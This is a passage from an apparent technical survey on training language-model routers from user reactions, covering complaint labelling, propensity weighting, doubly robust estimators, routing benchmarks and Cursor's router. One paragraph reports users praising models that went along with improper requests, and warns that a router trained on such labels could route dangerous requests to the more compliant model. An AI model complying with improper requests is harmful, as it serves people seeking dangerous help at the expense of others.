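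The edits users make after accepting text are more informative. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) followed developers at Tencent Cloud who received code suggestions while they typed. The system recorded the final code at the location of each suggestion and trained the model to produce that instead. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Developers need their code to work, so the final version is good evidence of what the suggestion should have been, although it also reflects changes of mind.

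Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine 100,000 WildChat conversations and found some failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations, the failure was plainly visible in only 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stops abruptly without explanation. Many of these users had little chance to complain, because 63% of the conversations contained a single user message. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were still silent, which is far too many for a service to treat silence as approval.

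### From a reaction to a number

To label reactions at scale, services and researchers have a language model read the conversation and mark the messages that comment on an earlier answer. The model can miss many of these messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with hand labels for every follow-up in 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini found 69% of the feedback in short excerpts, but only 36% in whole conversations. Current models should do better. These errors matter because a missed complaint looks the same in the labels as no complaint.

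The next step is to classify the reactions the model has found. Liu and colleagues distinguish praise from four kinds of negative message: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for clarification. Peng and colleagues use five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Their classifier assigns the middle level, which is for unclear messages, unless there is strong evidence for another.

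Kongsilp's experiments suggest that this caution is worthwhile. A small model worked for simulated shoppers by day and retrained each night on the attempts the classifier had accepted. With a version of the classifier that mistook polite resignation for success, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and for two weeks four of its five runs performed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 the model did no better than one that judged its own work.

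Some clear complaints are unjustified, such as when a user objects to a model's correct refusal of a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues looked for these cases separately and corrected only 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000. The reward model they trained preferred the correct refusal in 90.4% of test cases with these corrections and 28.5% without them. Praise can also be unjustified. Liu and colleagues found users praising models that went along with improper requests. If one of a service's models refuses more readily than the other, a router trained on uncorrected labels could learn to send dangerous requests to the more compliant one.

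Other complaints are fair but personal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model to classify whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified 47.9% of them that way. A person who reviewed 165 of the classifications agreed with 86.1%. If that share is typical, about half of all complaints are poor evidence that a request was too hard for the model that answered it. A classifier that sorts complaints this way needs to see the whole conversation. If the user had mentioned being vegan ten messages earlier, the model overlooked that detail, and a larger one might not have.

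The service then has to turn each label into a number. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, do this with keywords. Words such as "redo" count as −1 and words such as "thanks" as up to +1, and the system weakens the result if the user has changed the subject. Peng and colleagues number their four clear levels from 1 to 4 and train a model to predict the probability that a reaction will be above each level. The reward is the expected level:

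score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. This works for ranking answers, but a router can't compare a score of 2.6 with 4 cents of extra cost. It needs a probability of success to multiply by V, the value of a success. The simplest label for this is 0 if the answer drew a valid complaint and 1 if it didn't, with a later correction for labelling errors.

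A complaint can also be valid without being the router's fault. Hao and colleagues had this problem with a component that picks which of a user's remembered preferences to show the model. When it had picked relevant ones and the user was still unhappy, they counted only a fifth of the complaint against it. Without this kind of adjustment, what the component learned drifted badly. A router needs a similar adjustment, because a complaint about a failed file upload is not evidence of which model should have answered.

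Finally, people have to check a sample by hand. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two members of Liu's team reached 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact type. Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If 82% of messages are neutral, as in WildChat, a labeller that always answers "neutral" is right 82% of the time. This makes it harder to judge the result in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), which reports that manual review matched an AI's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases.

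Checking labels this way only shows that the classifier labels messages as a person would. Finding out whether the answers were good requires checking the answers themselves, including those users didn't complain about.

### The dispute over what complaints are worth

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from the content of users' complaints. Liu and colleagues took complaints from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare anonymous models. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers users had complained about, using either the complaint or the original request alone. They then trained two small models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind.

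On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on rewrites that used the complaints scored higher than models trained on rewrites that didn't in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, they scored lower in all four. The largest gap was 31.8 with the complaints against 51.7 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

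Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback works and that the usual evaluations miss the benefit. They tested whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. For the controlled test, a model made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers and wrote a matching complaint for each. The faults included swapping cause and effect and deleting a crucial step. They also collected 1,000 real complaints. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each answer with and without the complaint, and a third model judged whether the revision had fixed the problem.

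On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Yet when the judge compared the revisions overall, it usually preferred the one written without the complaint. This held even for the 215 problems that the large model fixed only when given the complaint, where the judge chose the successful revision just 34% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to favour. An AI judge also scored the models in Liu and colleagues' study, so the same bias could have hidden some benefit there.

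The reply is convincing about planted errors, where the correct fix is known and human annotators largely agreed with the judge (kappa 0.81). On real conversations the agreement was weak (kappa 0.24 on 63 samples), so the rise from 70% to 89% is much less certain. The test also favours revisions made with the complaint, because the judge assesses whether they addressed it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that training on complaints helps a model answer new questions better, which is what Liu and colleagues tested.

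A router needs less information from a complaint than either study does. It has to know that an answer failed and that the larger model would have done better, but not how to write the better answer. When asked to improve an answer that a user had complained about, without being given the complaint, the large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases and the small one in 26%. This suggests that a larger model could solve many of the problems people complain about without any help from the complaint. The weak human agreement limits this conclusion too, and both models were given the faulty answer, which a router's chosen model normally doesn't have.

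### Training the answering model on follow-ups

Two recent methods use follow-up messages to improve the model that writes the answers. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, find messages in which a user tries again with feedback, have the model use that feedback to rewrite its earlier answer, and train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also give the model a summary of what each user tends to like, drawn from past conversations. Ten people who compared the results preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 73% of the time. Discarding poor rewrites and low-quality conversations raised the gain in an automated evaluation from 2.5 points to 23.4.

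Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. They calculate how likely the model would have been to write each token of its answer had it already seen the user's next message:

signal for a token = log P(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) − log P(token, given the conversation)

If a user asks for a yes or no and objects to getting a full sentence, the model assigns lower probability to the tokens after "yes" once the objection is added to its context, and training makes it less likely to write them. The method improved Qwen3-8B modestly on every main benchmark when the training conversations had been selected for feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly.

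A router can't change the wording of an answer, so neither method transfers directly, but the lessons about data still apply. It matters that the data is filtered and that it comes from many users. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount from ten, and Peng and colleagues also found that more users helped. For a router, having many users also limits the influence of a few habitual complainers. The hindsight calculation may be useful for finding reactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the signal was close to zero when the next message was unrelated to the answer, so a service could use the size of the signal to separate reactions from changes of subject.

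Users may also adapt to the training. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. If complaining reliably gets people the large model, some will complain about good answers from the small one.

### How missing complaints shrink the gap

In the running example, the small model succeeds on 50% of hard requests and the large model on 80%. Suppose that the service can see only complaints, and that users complain about 40% of failures and 5% of successes. Let *a* be the share of failures that draw a complaint and *b* the share of successes that do. Then

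complaint rate = a × (1 − p) + b × p = a − (a − b) × p

Each point added to the success rate therefore lowers the complaint rate by only *a* − *b* points, here 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Users complain about the small model on 22.5% of hard requests and about the large one on 12%, so the true gap of 30 points in success rate appears as a gap of 10.5 points in complaint rate.

A router that counted every answer without a complaint as a success would value the large model's advantage at 5.25 cents instead of 15. That still exceeds the extra cost of 4 cents, so the router would choose correctly, but by a margin of only 1.25 cents. It would choose wrongly if the factor of 0.35 fell below 4/15, or about 0.27. In Potts and Sudhof's full sample, users gave some overt sign in 21% of failed conversations. At that rate, the factor would be 0.16 and the apparent advantage 2.4 cents. A detector that found only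 36% of the complaints would also lead to the wrong choice, because the 10.5 points would shrink to 3.8, worth 1.9 cents, even if it never flagged a message that wasn't a complaint.

Collecting more data reduces random variation but doesn't remove this error. In the example, detecting the gap from complaints takes between five and six times as many requests as it would if the service could see success directly. Complaints are even less reliable as labels for individual answers. On easy requests, about 70% of complaints about the small model would concern answers that had succeeded, because so few fail. On hard requests, 39% of the small model's answers that drew no complaint would be failures.

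So far users have complained equally readily about both models, but people who use the large model may expect more of it. If they therefore complain about 60% of its failures, its complaint rate on hard requests rises from 12% to 16%, even though its answers are no worse.

| Hard requests | Small model | Large model | Gap | Value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 15 cents |
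| Complaints, if users report 40% of both models' failures | 22.5% | 12% | 10.5 points | 5.25 cents |
| Complaints, if they report 60% of the large model's | 22.5% | 16% | 6.5 points | 3.25 cents |

The larger model's apparent advantage is now less than the extra 4 cents it costs. A router that uses this estimate without correcting it will keep hard requests on the small model and lose 11 cents on each.

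Differences of this size between groups of users are plausible. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to rate users' skill with AI and look for failures in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because the skill ratings gave credit for questioning and refining answers. The cause hardly matters for a router, because if skilled users choose the large model more often, as Anthropic's figures on programmers suggest they might, a larger share of its failures will be visible than of the small model's.

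A service that knows *a* and *b* can undo the distortion by solving the formula for p:

p = (a − complaint rate) / (a − b)

This gives (0.40 − 0.225) / 0.35, or 50%, for the small model and (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.55, or 80%, for the large one. Using the small model's values for both would put the large model at 69%. The gap would then be 19 points instead of 30, which is still wide enough for the right decision.

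To estimate *a* and *b*, experts must judge a random sample of each model's answers without regard to how users reacted. For hard requests as a whole, those judgements would measure the gap between the models better than complaints do. Complaints become useful when the service wants to compare the models on hundreds of narrower kinds of request, each with thousands of reactions but few expert judgements. The service then has to assume that people complain equally readily about every kind of failure. That is doubtful, since a programmer can run the code and see it fail, while someone asking about medieval trade routes may never find out that the answer was wrong. In Potts and Sudhof's data, software development was the field most strongly associated with visible failures. A service should therefore estimate *a* and *b* separately at least for requests whose answers users can easily test and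 for those they can't.

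## Correcting for answers nobody saw

Even with perfect labels, half of the evidence would be missing. When the large model answers a request, the log can show whether it succeeded, but not what the small model would have done. Statisticians would call the model the treatment and the missing result a counterfactual outcome. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes estimating causal effects as, in a sense, a missing data problem, because each case receives only one treatment.

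Users and routers tend to send harder requests to the large model, so the two models' records come from different mixtures of requests. This is selection bias, and it can make the better model look worse. The missing results would do little harm if requests were assigned to models at random.

### How raw averages can mislead

Suppose that 90% of the hard requests and 10% of the easy ones in the earlier example of 1,000 requests went to the large model. Suppose also, for now, that the service correctly records whether each answer succeeded, so there are no labelling errors.

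| | Successes on hard requests | Successes on easy requests | Success rate in the log | True rate on all 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 144 of 180 | 77.6 of 80 | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| Small model | 10 of 20 | 684 of 720 | 93.8% | 86.0% |

The large model does better than the small one on both hard and easy requests, yet its average in the log is more than 8 points lower because 69% of the requests it received were hard, compared with 3% for the small model. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In their survey *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn that router logs can mislead developers in this way.

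A service that relied on the raw averages would send every request to the small model, which seems both cheaper and better. Its net value would fall from about 437 dollars per 1,000 requests under the current assignment to 420.

The obvious fix is to compare the models separately on hard and easy requests, but real logs don't record difficulty. They record the text of each request, and hardly any two texts are the same, so few requests can be matched across models.

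### Weighting records by propensity

The propensity is the probability that the logging policy (the rule or habit that assigned requests to models) sent a given request to a given model. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that comparing cases with equal propensities removes the bias due to all the recorded characteristics, however many there are. So two requests can look quite different and still be comparable, on average, if they were equally likely to go to the large model.

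Inverse propensity weighting applies this by giving each record a weight of one over its propensity. If *yᵢ* is 1 when the answer to request *i* succeeded and 0 when it failed, and *e(xᵢ, m)* is the propensity of model *m* for a request with recorded features *xᵢ*, then

estimated success rate of m = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ / e(xᵢ, m), summed over the requests that m answered

where *n* counts all the requests, including those the other model answered. The large model received one easy request in ten, so each of its easy records has to stand for ten requests. Its 77.6 easy successes count as 776 and its 144 hard ones as 144/0.9, or 160. The total is 936 out of 1,000, which is the true 93.6%. For the small model, 10/0.1 plus 684/0.9 gives 860, or 86.0%.

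The method comes from survey statistics and dates back to *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952). If a survey is more likely to include some households than others, the method weights each reply by the inverse of that household's chance of selection.

The analyst can use the same weights to evaluate a routing rule that the service has never used, keeping only the records in which the rule would have picked the model that answered. For the rule "large model for hard requests only", those are the 180 hard requests that went to the large model and the 720 easy ones that went to the small one. All of them have a propensity of 0.9, so dividing their 828 successes by 0.9 gives 920, which matches the figure in the first section.

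Weighting can produce estimates with high variance. Most of the large model's estimated 936 successes come from about 80 easy records that each count ten times. If chance had sent it 90 easy requests instead, its estimated success rate would have been about 103%, which is impossible. With 1,000 requests, the standard error of that rate is 8.4 percentage points. For the "hard requests only" rule, the standard error is 1.3 points, because that rule mostly agrees with what the logging policy did. Logs are therefore much better for evaluating small changes to the current policy than radical ones.

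### Combining the weights with predictions

The alternative to weighting is to predict the missing results. An outcome model learns from each model's records to estimate *g(x, m)*, the chance that model *m* would succeed on a request with features *x*. The estimate is then the average prediction:

estimated success rate of m = (1/n) × Σ g(xᵢ, m), summed over all requests

This method needs no propensities and its estimates vary much less from sample to sample, but they are only as accurate as the outcome model's predictions. An outcome model that did not account for the difficulty of requests would predict 85.2% for the large model on every request and repeat the original mistake. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the outcome model is fitted without regard to the policy being evaluated, so it may be most accurate on requests that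 matter little for that policy.

The doubly robust estimator uses both methods:

estimated success rate of m = (1/n) × Σ [ g(xᵢ, m) + (yᵢ − g(xᵢ, m)) / e(xᵢ, m) ]

The analyst starts with a prediction for every request. The second term in the brackets applies only to requests that *m* answered, where the log has the real result. For these, the analyst adds the prediction error, scaled up to represent similar requests that went to the other model.

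The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Suppose the outcome model predicts that the large model has an 85.2% chance of success on every request, which gives 852 successes. The large model actually does slightly worse than that on the hard requests it handled and much better on the easy ones. With correct propensities, the scaled errors add up to 84 and bring the total to the correct 936. If the predictions are right for each kind of request, the errors average out to zero, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate.

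In practice, both the predictions and the weights will be somewhat wrong. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the two errors. If the predictions are 10 points too low everywhere and the weights are 10% too small, the outcome model alone is off by 10 points, weighting alone by 9.4, and the doubly robust estimate by only 1. Good predictions also reduce the variance, because the large weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole results. With accurate predictions, the standard error for the large model in the example drops from 8.4 points to 1.7.

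Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on contextual bandits, problems in which a system picks one option for each case and sees only that option's result. They used nine public classification datasets and, for each example, revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was right. The doubly robust estimates were usually closer to the truth than the weighted ones, and the difference was larger when they used the estimates to train a classifier. On one set of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 64% with weighting alone to 9% with the doubly robust estimates. The gain was smaller in a task based on real visits to a web portal, where the estimate's typical error fell by 13.6% on average.

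The formula is older than its use in machine learning. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), Dudík and colleagues credit its form to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who proposed it in 1976, and also cite 1994 work by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao. A related approach can correct labels as well as missing answers. In *Meta-Router* (2025), the treatment is how an answer was judged, either by a reliable standard or by users' preferences. Its estimated effect is the bias in the preference data, which can vary by kind of request.

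### What the corrections assume

All these methods depend on assumptions that researchers cannot confirm from a log. The strongest is that the log records everything that influenced both the choice of model and the result. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that a randomised experiment guarantees this, but that researchers usually don't know whether it holds in other studies.

In chat logs it often won't, because users know things about their task that they don't type. For example, two programmers may both write "fix this failing test", but one has just seen the test fail, while the other has spent an afternoon on it and picks the large model for that reason. Suppose the 200 hard requests in the example are split evenly between these two cases and look the same in the log.

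| | Share sent to the large model | Large model succeeds | Small model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new problems | 82% | 95% | 80% |
| 100 stubborn problems | 98% | 65% | 20% |
| True average | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Average in the log | | 78.7% | 74% |

The small model received 18 new problems and only 2 stubborn ones, so it looks nearly as good as the large one. The apparent gap of 4.7 points is worth 2.3 cents, less than the extra 4 cents the large model costs, so a router trained on this data would send all these requests to the small model. But the large model is worth its price on both kinds of problem. Weighting can't correct this error, because every request in the group appears to have the same 90% propensity, and more data can't correct it either.

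An unrecorded influence causes this problem only if it affects both the choice of model and the result. Someone who picks the small model because their allowance is running low doesn't necessarily have an easier request, so choices like this provide useful comparisons. But when the service infers success from complaints, it also has to consider what affects whether users complain, such as their skill with AI.

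Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for these influences. They suggest exploring methods that give a range instead of a single estimate. The range can be very wide. The large model answered 90% of the hard requests and succeeded on 80% of those, so its success rate on all hard requests must lie between 72% (if it would have failed on all the others) and 82%. The small model answered only 10% and succeeded on half of those, so its rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Without further assumptions, the log doesn't show which model is better at hard requests. Sensitivity analysis, a less drastic approach, estimates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change the decision. Frauen and colleagues note that how to adapt it to evaluating language models remains largely open.

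The methods also assume that every model had some chance of receiving every request. A fixed router violates this assumption. If it always sends contracts to the large model, the small model's propensity for contracts is zero, and the log has no records of the small model handling contracts to weight. An outcome model will still produce a prediction, but only by extrapolating from other requests. In the example, the ideal rule sends only hard requests to the large model, so its log would have no records of the small model handling hard requests. The small model would have a 95% success rate, all on easy requests, and an outcome model that extended this figure to hard requests would rate it above the large model's 80%.

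Zero propensities also arise without a router. People on a free plan can't choose a model it excludes, and a newly released model has no records. Very small propensities are almost as troublesome, since a record with a propensity of 1% is weighted 100 times. Frauen and colleagues list this problem, known as weak overlap, among the open questions for learning from logs.

A further assumption is that the result for one request doesn't depend on which models answered the others. Rosenbaum and Rubin mention that this assumption can fail when cases compete for resources, as requests do when they draw on one subscriber's allowance. It fails more often within a conversation. If the small model gives a wrong answer and the user then switches, the large model has to continue a confused conversation with an annoyed user. The problem is worse in systems that search, call tools and route several times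 before answering, because each step changes the input to the next. Frauen and colleagues regard evaluating such sequences of decisions from logs as an open problem.

### A test on routing benchmarks

Tsiourvas and colleagues applied the doubly robust estimator to routing in *Causal LLM Routing*. Their method first estimates each model's propensity and expected reward for every request, and combines the two into doubly robust estimates of the reward each model would have earned. It then trains the router to minimise regret, the difference between the reward of the best model and the reward of the model the router picks. Since a choice between models is all or nothing, which makes gradual training difficult, one version lets the router split each request between models during training:

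regret for one request = best estimated reward − Σ (share given to m × estimated reward of m), summed over the models

The shares sum to one, and training moves them towards the model with the highest estimated reward. Once trained, the router sends the whole request to the model with the largest share. Most earlier methods predicted accuracy and cost separately and compared the totals, so errors in the separate predictions could add up.

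Tsiourvas and colleagues created the observational data for these tests from two benchmarks rather than collecting it from users. The benchmarks, RouterBench (11 models) and SPROUT (13 models), contain every model's result on every prompt, and the researchers hid all but one result per prompt. This let them compare each router with one trained on all the results. The table gives some of their SPROUT scores, averaged over ten runs. Each score is the accuracy minus a charge for cost, in percentage points, and the column headings give the value of a correct answer implied by that charge.

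| How the router learned | Cost ignored | Correct answer worth 0.5 cents | Worth 0.2 cents | Worth 0.1 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From every model's results | 86.0 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| From one result, no correction | 66.9 | 61.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| From one result, outcome model | 83.3 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| From one result, doubly robust predictions | 83.5 | 72.4 | 63.6 | 54.6 |
| From one result, doubly robust and regret | 85.0 | 73.9 | 65.5 | 57.0 |

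The full method came within 2 points of a router that had seen every result, which is encouraging for anyone who has only a log, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from correcting selection bias. Tsiourvas and colleagues attribute the second row's poor scores to the lack of a correction. Yet the outcome model in the third row does not use propensities either, and when cost is ignored, both methods only have to predict accuracy. Part of the 16-point gap between them may therefore come from other differences in how the two routers were built. Adding propensities to the outcome model improved the score by at most 0.4 points on SPROUT in these columns, and often lowered it slightly on RouterBench. Training on regret added another 1.4 to 2.4 points on SPROUT. On RouterBench, the regret-trained version in the table scored below the plain outcome model when cost mattered most.

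Propensities may have mattered so little because the simulated logs were only mildly biased. A model that answered a prompt correctly was at most 2.7 times as likely to be logged as one that got it wrong. Every model also had at least a 3% chance of being logged on every prompt, which a fixed router would not provide. The bias was also unusual in that each model tended to get the prompts it could answer, whereas the large model in the running example gets the requests it is most likely to fail. Because selection in these logs depended on whether the model answered correctly, the features available to the router may not fully account for it.

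The winning router appears to have done very little routing in some tests. When a correct answer was worth half a cent, it scored exactly 73.89 in all ten runs, although each run used a new simulated log and a newly trained router. The simplest explanation is that it sent every prompt to the same model each time. The values tested for a correct answer were also far below the 50 cents in the running example, so the tests provide little evidence about services whose users care much more about getting a correct answer than about its price.

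### Routers that retrain on their own decisions

Once a router is in use, its decisions determine which results appear in the next log. If it overrates the small model on some kind of request, it will send those requests to the small model and the failures will be recorded. If it underrates the small model, it will stop sending those requests to it, and the error can last indefinitely because no new results will arrive to correct it.

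These mistakes are also easy to make. Suppose a service divides its easy requests into many narrow kinds and has five results from the small model on each. The small model succeeds on 95% of these requests, so each kind has a 23% chance of at least one failure among its five results. For the kinds with a failure, the small model's measured success rate is 80% or lower, against 97% for the large model, and the large model seems well worth its extra 4 cents. The router would send almost a quarter of the kinds to the large model and lose 3 cents on each of those requests. Nothing in later logs would look wrong, because the large model would do well on them.

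*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) tests how routers behave under these conditions. The benchmark holds the results of seven open models on tens of thousands of tasks, but it shows a router only the result of the model it selected. In one test, the routers started with a log of tasks assigned to models at random. In each of five rounds, they then trained on all the data so far and routed the next batch. Most routers hardly improved. Li and colleagues blame confirmation bias, in which routers trained on their own past decisions reinforce their initial blind spots. They conclude that the diversity of the observations matters more than their number.

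The exception was BaRP, the router from *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), which learns from the score and cost of the selected model and sometimes tries alternatives. It improved from 0.294 to 0.320 on a scale where 1 means always picking the fastest model that answers correctly. This is a small gain from a single method, and gains across several routers that try alternatives would be stronger evidence.

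Other results in the same study show that a router can still learn the wrong thing from random assignment. Routers that Li and colleagues trained on a random log with one result per task were on average 24.7 points more accurate than routers trained on every model's results, but they chose much slower models. One sent every task to the largest model, which was right 89.1% of the time but was the fastest correct model for only 9.1% of tasks.

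Li and colleagues explain that a router can't learn whether a faster model would also have been right if its training data never includes two models on the same task. They also trained several of the routers only on successful records, to predict which model had produced each success, and this probably contributed. In the running example, that approach would send every request to the large model, because it succeeds slightly more often even on easy ones, and the net value would be only 418 dollars. A router that estimated each model's chance of success and then subtracted the costs could learn the right rule from the same random log.

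Routers trained on non-random logs can also copy the router that produced them. Li and colleagues used three language-model routers of differing quality to produce logs, then trained other routers on those logs. The new routers' scores closely followed those of the router that had produced their log, and none beat it on the measure that combines accuracy with speed.

### Randomising a small share of traffic

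The practical remedy is to route a small share of requests at random and record the probabilities. If the service assigns 5% of requests by a fair coin toss and routes the rest as usual, each model has a propensity of at least 2.5% on every request. Within the randomised share, the choice of model doesn't depend on the task, so hidden knowledge about the task can't bias the comparison.

Randomising a small share of requests costs little. Compared with the ideal rule in the example, a coin toss picks the wrong model half the time, and each wrong pick loses 11 cents on a hard request or 3 cents on an easy one. The average loss is 2.3 cents per randomised request, so randomising 50 of 1,000 requests loses 1.15 dollars out of 442.

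The greater drawback is the time needed to collect enough data. To measure the 30-point gap on hard requests with a standard error of 5 points, using only the randomised share, the service needs about 330 randomised hard requests. At 5% randomisation, collecting them takes about 33,000 requests in total and costs about 38 dollars in worse answers and extra computing. If the service sees only complaints, it needs five to six times as many requests. It also needs a separate sample for each narrower kind of request it wants to distinguish, so an outcome model that shares information between similar requests remains useful. Algorithms can reduce the cost further by adjusting how much they explore as they learn.

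A service can randomise a smaller share of requests where a mistake would do more harm, such as on medical questions, as long as the probability of choosing each model stays above zero. It should log these probabilities when it makes the decision, along with the features the router used and the versions of the router and both models. Reconstructing the probabilities later means estimating them, and the estimates will be wrong if the router used information missing from the log.

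The coin toss can normally cover only requests that the service routes itself, because overriding someone who has picked a model would be hard to justify. The results may not apply to people who choose for themselves, whose requests are probably different. For them, the service must still correct its ordinary logs, but it can at least check how well its corrections work. *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies* ran this kind of check using data from an earlier evaluation of an American job-training programme, and found that propensity methods succeeded in estimating the programme's effect without a randomised comparison group. A service could likewise set aside its randomised results, estimate the same gap from the rest of the log, and see whether the two estimates agree.

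Running the other model on old requests is a cheaper way to fill in some of the missing data. For a few cents, the service can get the answer that the user never saw, but not the user's reaction to it, so someone or something else has to judge the answer.

Finally, if the coin toss decides which model answers each message separately, the large model may have to continue from the small model's mistakes, and its results will partly reflect them. Assigning one model to the whole conversation avoids this but gives the service fewer independent cases to learn from.

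## Training the router

A service that has labelled its users' reactions can train a router on stored logs or let the router learn while serving. To train on logs, the service fits a model that predicts how each request will turn out, turns the predictions into a rule and tests the rule before release. A router that learns while serving adjusts its estimates after each reaction, which may change its next decision.

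Training on stored logs suits a busy service whose evidence arrives slowly, such as a coding tool that can wait weeks to find out whether developers keep a piece of code. Engineers can also weight the logs by propensity and inspect the routing rule before deploying it. Learning while serving suits a service that has no logs yet, or whose models change faster than it can retrain its router. However, this approach needs quick reactions from users, and the router's mistakes affect real users while it learns. *OrcaRouter* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its router first trains on data in which every model has answered every request, then either stays fixed or keeps learning from users' reactions to the models it picks.

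### Cursor's router

The most detailed public account of a router trained on usage is *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (O'Keefe and Volkov, August 2026). It explains how the company behind Cursor, a programming tool in which an AI agent writes and edits code, built its router. SpaceX now owns Cursor and has renamed it Grok Build (Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026).

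Training began with hundreds of thousands of turns, sampled from live traffic across a range of models. A turn is one message from a developer and the agent's work in response. Each turn's record includes the information available to the router, such as the type of task and the agent's recent actions, along with the turn's performance and cost. Performance is judged by what the developer does next. Moving on to another task is a strong positive signal, and correcting the agent is a strong negative one.

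The cost of a turn depends on how many tokens it used and their price. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed and stored. Switching models mid-conversation loses this discount because the new model has to process the whole conversation from the start, an expense that benchmarks often miss.

A predictor called Compass learns from the performance signal to estimate whether the developer will be satisfied. In a check on live traffic, 96% of the turns Compass rated most likely to succeed received a positive signal, compared with 71% of those it rated least likely. If the predicted satisfaction is above a threshold, the turn stays on Grok, a cheap model. Otherwise the router upgrades it to a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Raising the threshold upgrades more turns.

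To choose among the frontier models, the router classifies the turn by the part of the software it concerns (such as the database), by the task (such as fixing a bug) and by features not tied to either, such as whether the work is visual. O'Keefe and Volkov found that no model was best at everything. OpenAI's Sol did especially well at planning, Anthropic's Opus at database queries and Fable at debugging. A frontier model is eligible for a category only if Cursor is roughly 75% confident that the model outperforms the cheap one there. An optimiser then picks the mix of eligible models with the largest expected performance gain that keeps the average cost per turn within a budget.

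Cursor tuned the thresholds and budgets on one part of the data and checked the resulting policies on a held-out part. It then tested the best policies on live traffic. The table compares the results of two modes, Auto Balance and Auto Intelligence, which has the larger budget. The launch figures come from Cursor's July 2026 announcement.

| | At launch | In August |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Intelligence compared with Fable | Similar satisfaction, about 60% cheaper | Higher satisfaction, 68% cheaper |
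| Auto Balance compared with Opus 4.8 | Higher satisfaction, about 36% cheaper | Higher satisfaction, 41% cheaper |

These are Cursor's own figures, and the size of the saving depends on what Cursor measures. At launch, it also reported the cost per commit (a set of changes that a developer saves to the project), which was $6.76 for Auto Intelligence and $12.69 for Fable, a saving of 47% instead of 60%. Three large customers saved 30–50% during early access, but Cursor calculated this by pricing the same traffic at Opus 4.8's rates, which assumes that Opus would have used as many tokens.

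Cursor also has a commercial reason to send routine work to Grok 4.5, though it may well be the best cheap model for the job. According to Cursor's *Changelog*, the router requires Grok 4.5 as a cheap option. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division trained the model with Cursor.

### Why a hard request may not need a larger model

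O'Keefe and Volkov treat predicted dissatisfaction as a sign of complexity, because developers rarely need to correct simple work such as making a commit. But a router should upgrade a request only if the larger model would do enough better to cover its extra price:

V × (p_large − p_small) > c_large − c_small

In the running example, a success is worth 50 cents and the large model costs 4 cents more, so it is worth using only if it is at least 8 percentage points more likely to succeed. Predicting that a developer will be dissatisfied with one answer doesn't show whether the large model meets that threshold. Like the confidence scores in a cascade, the prediction may pick out requests that are too hard for both models. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) observes that both models fail on the hardest questions.

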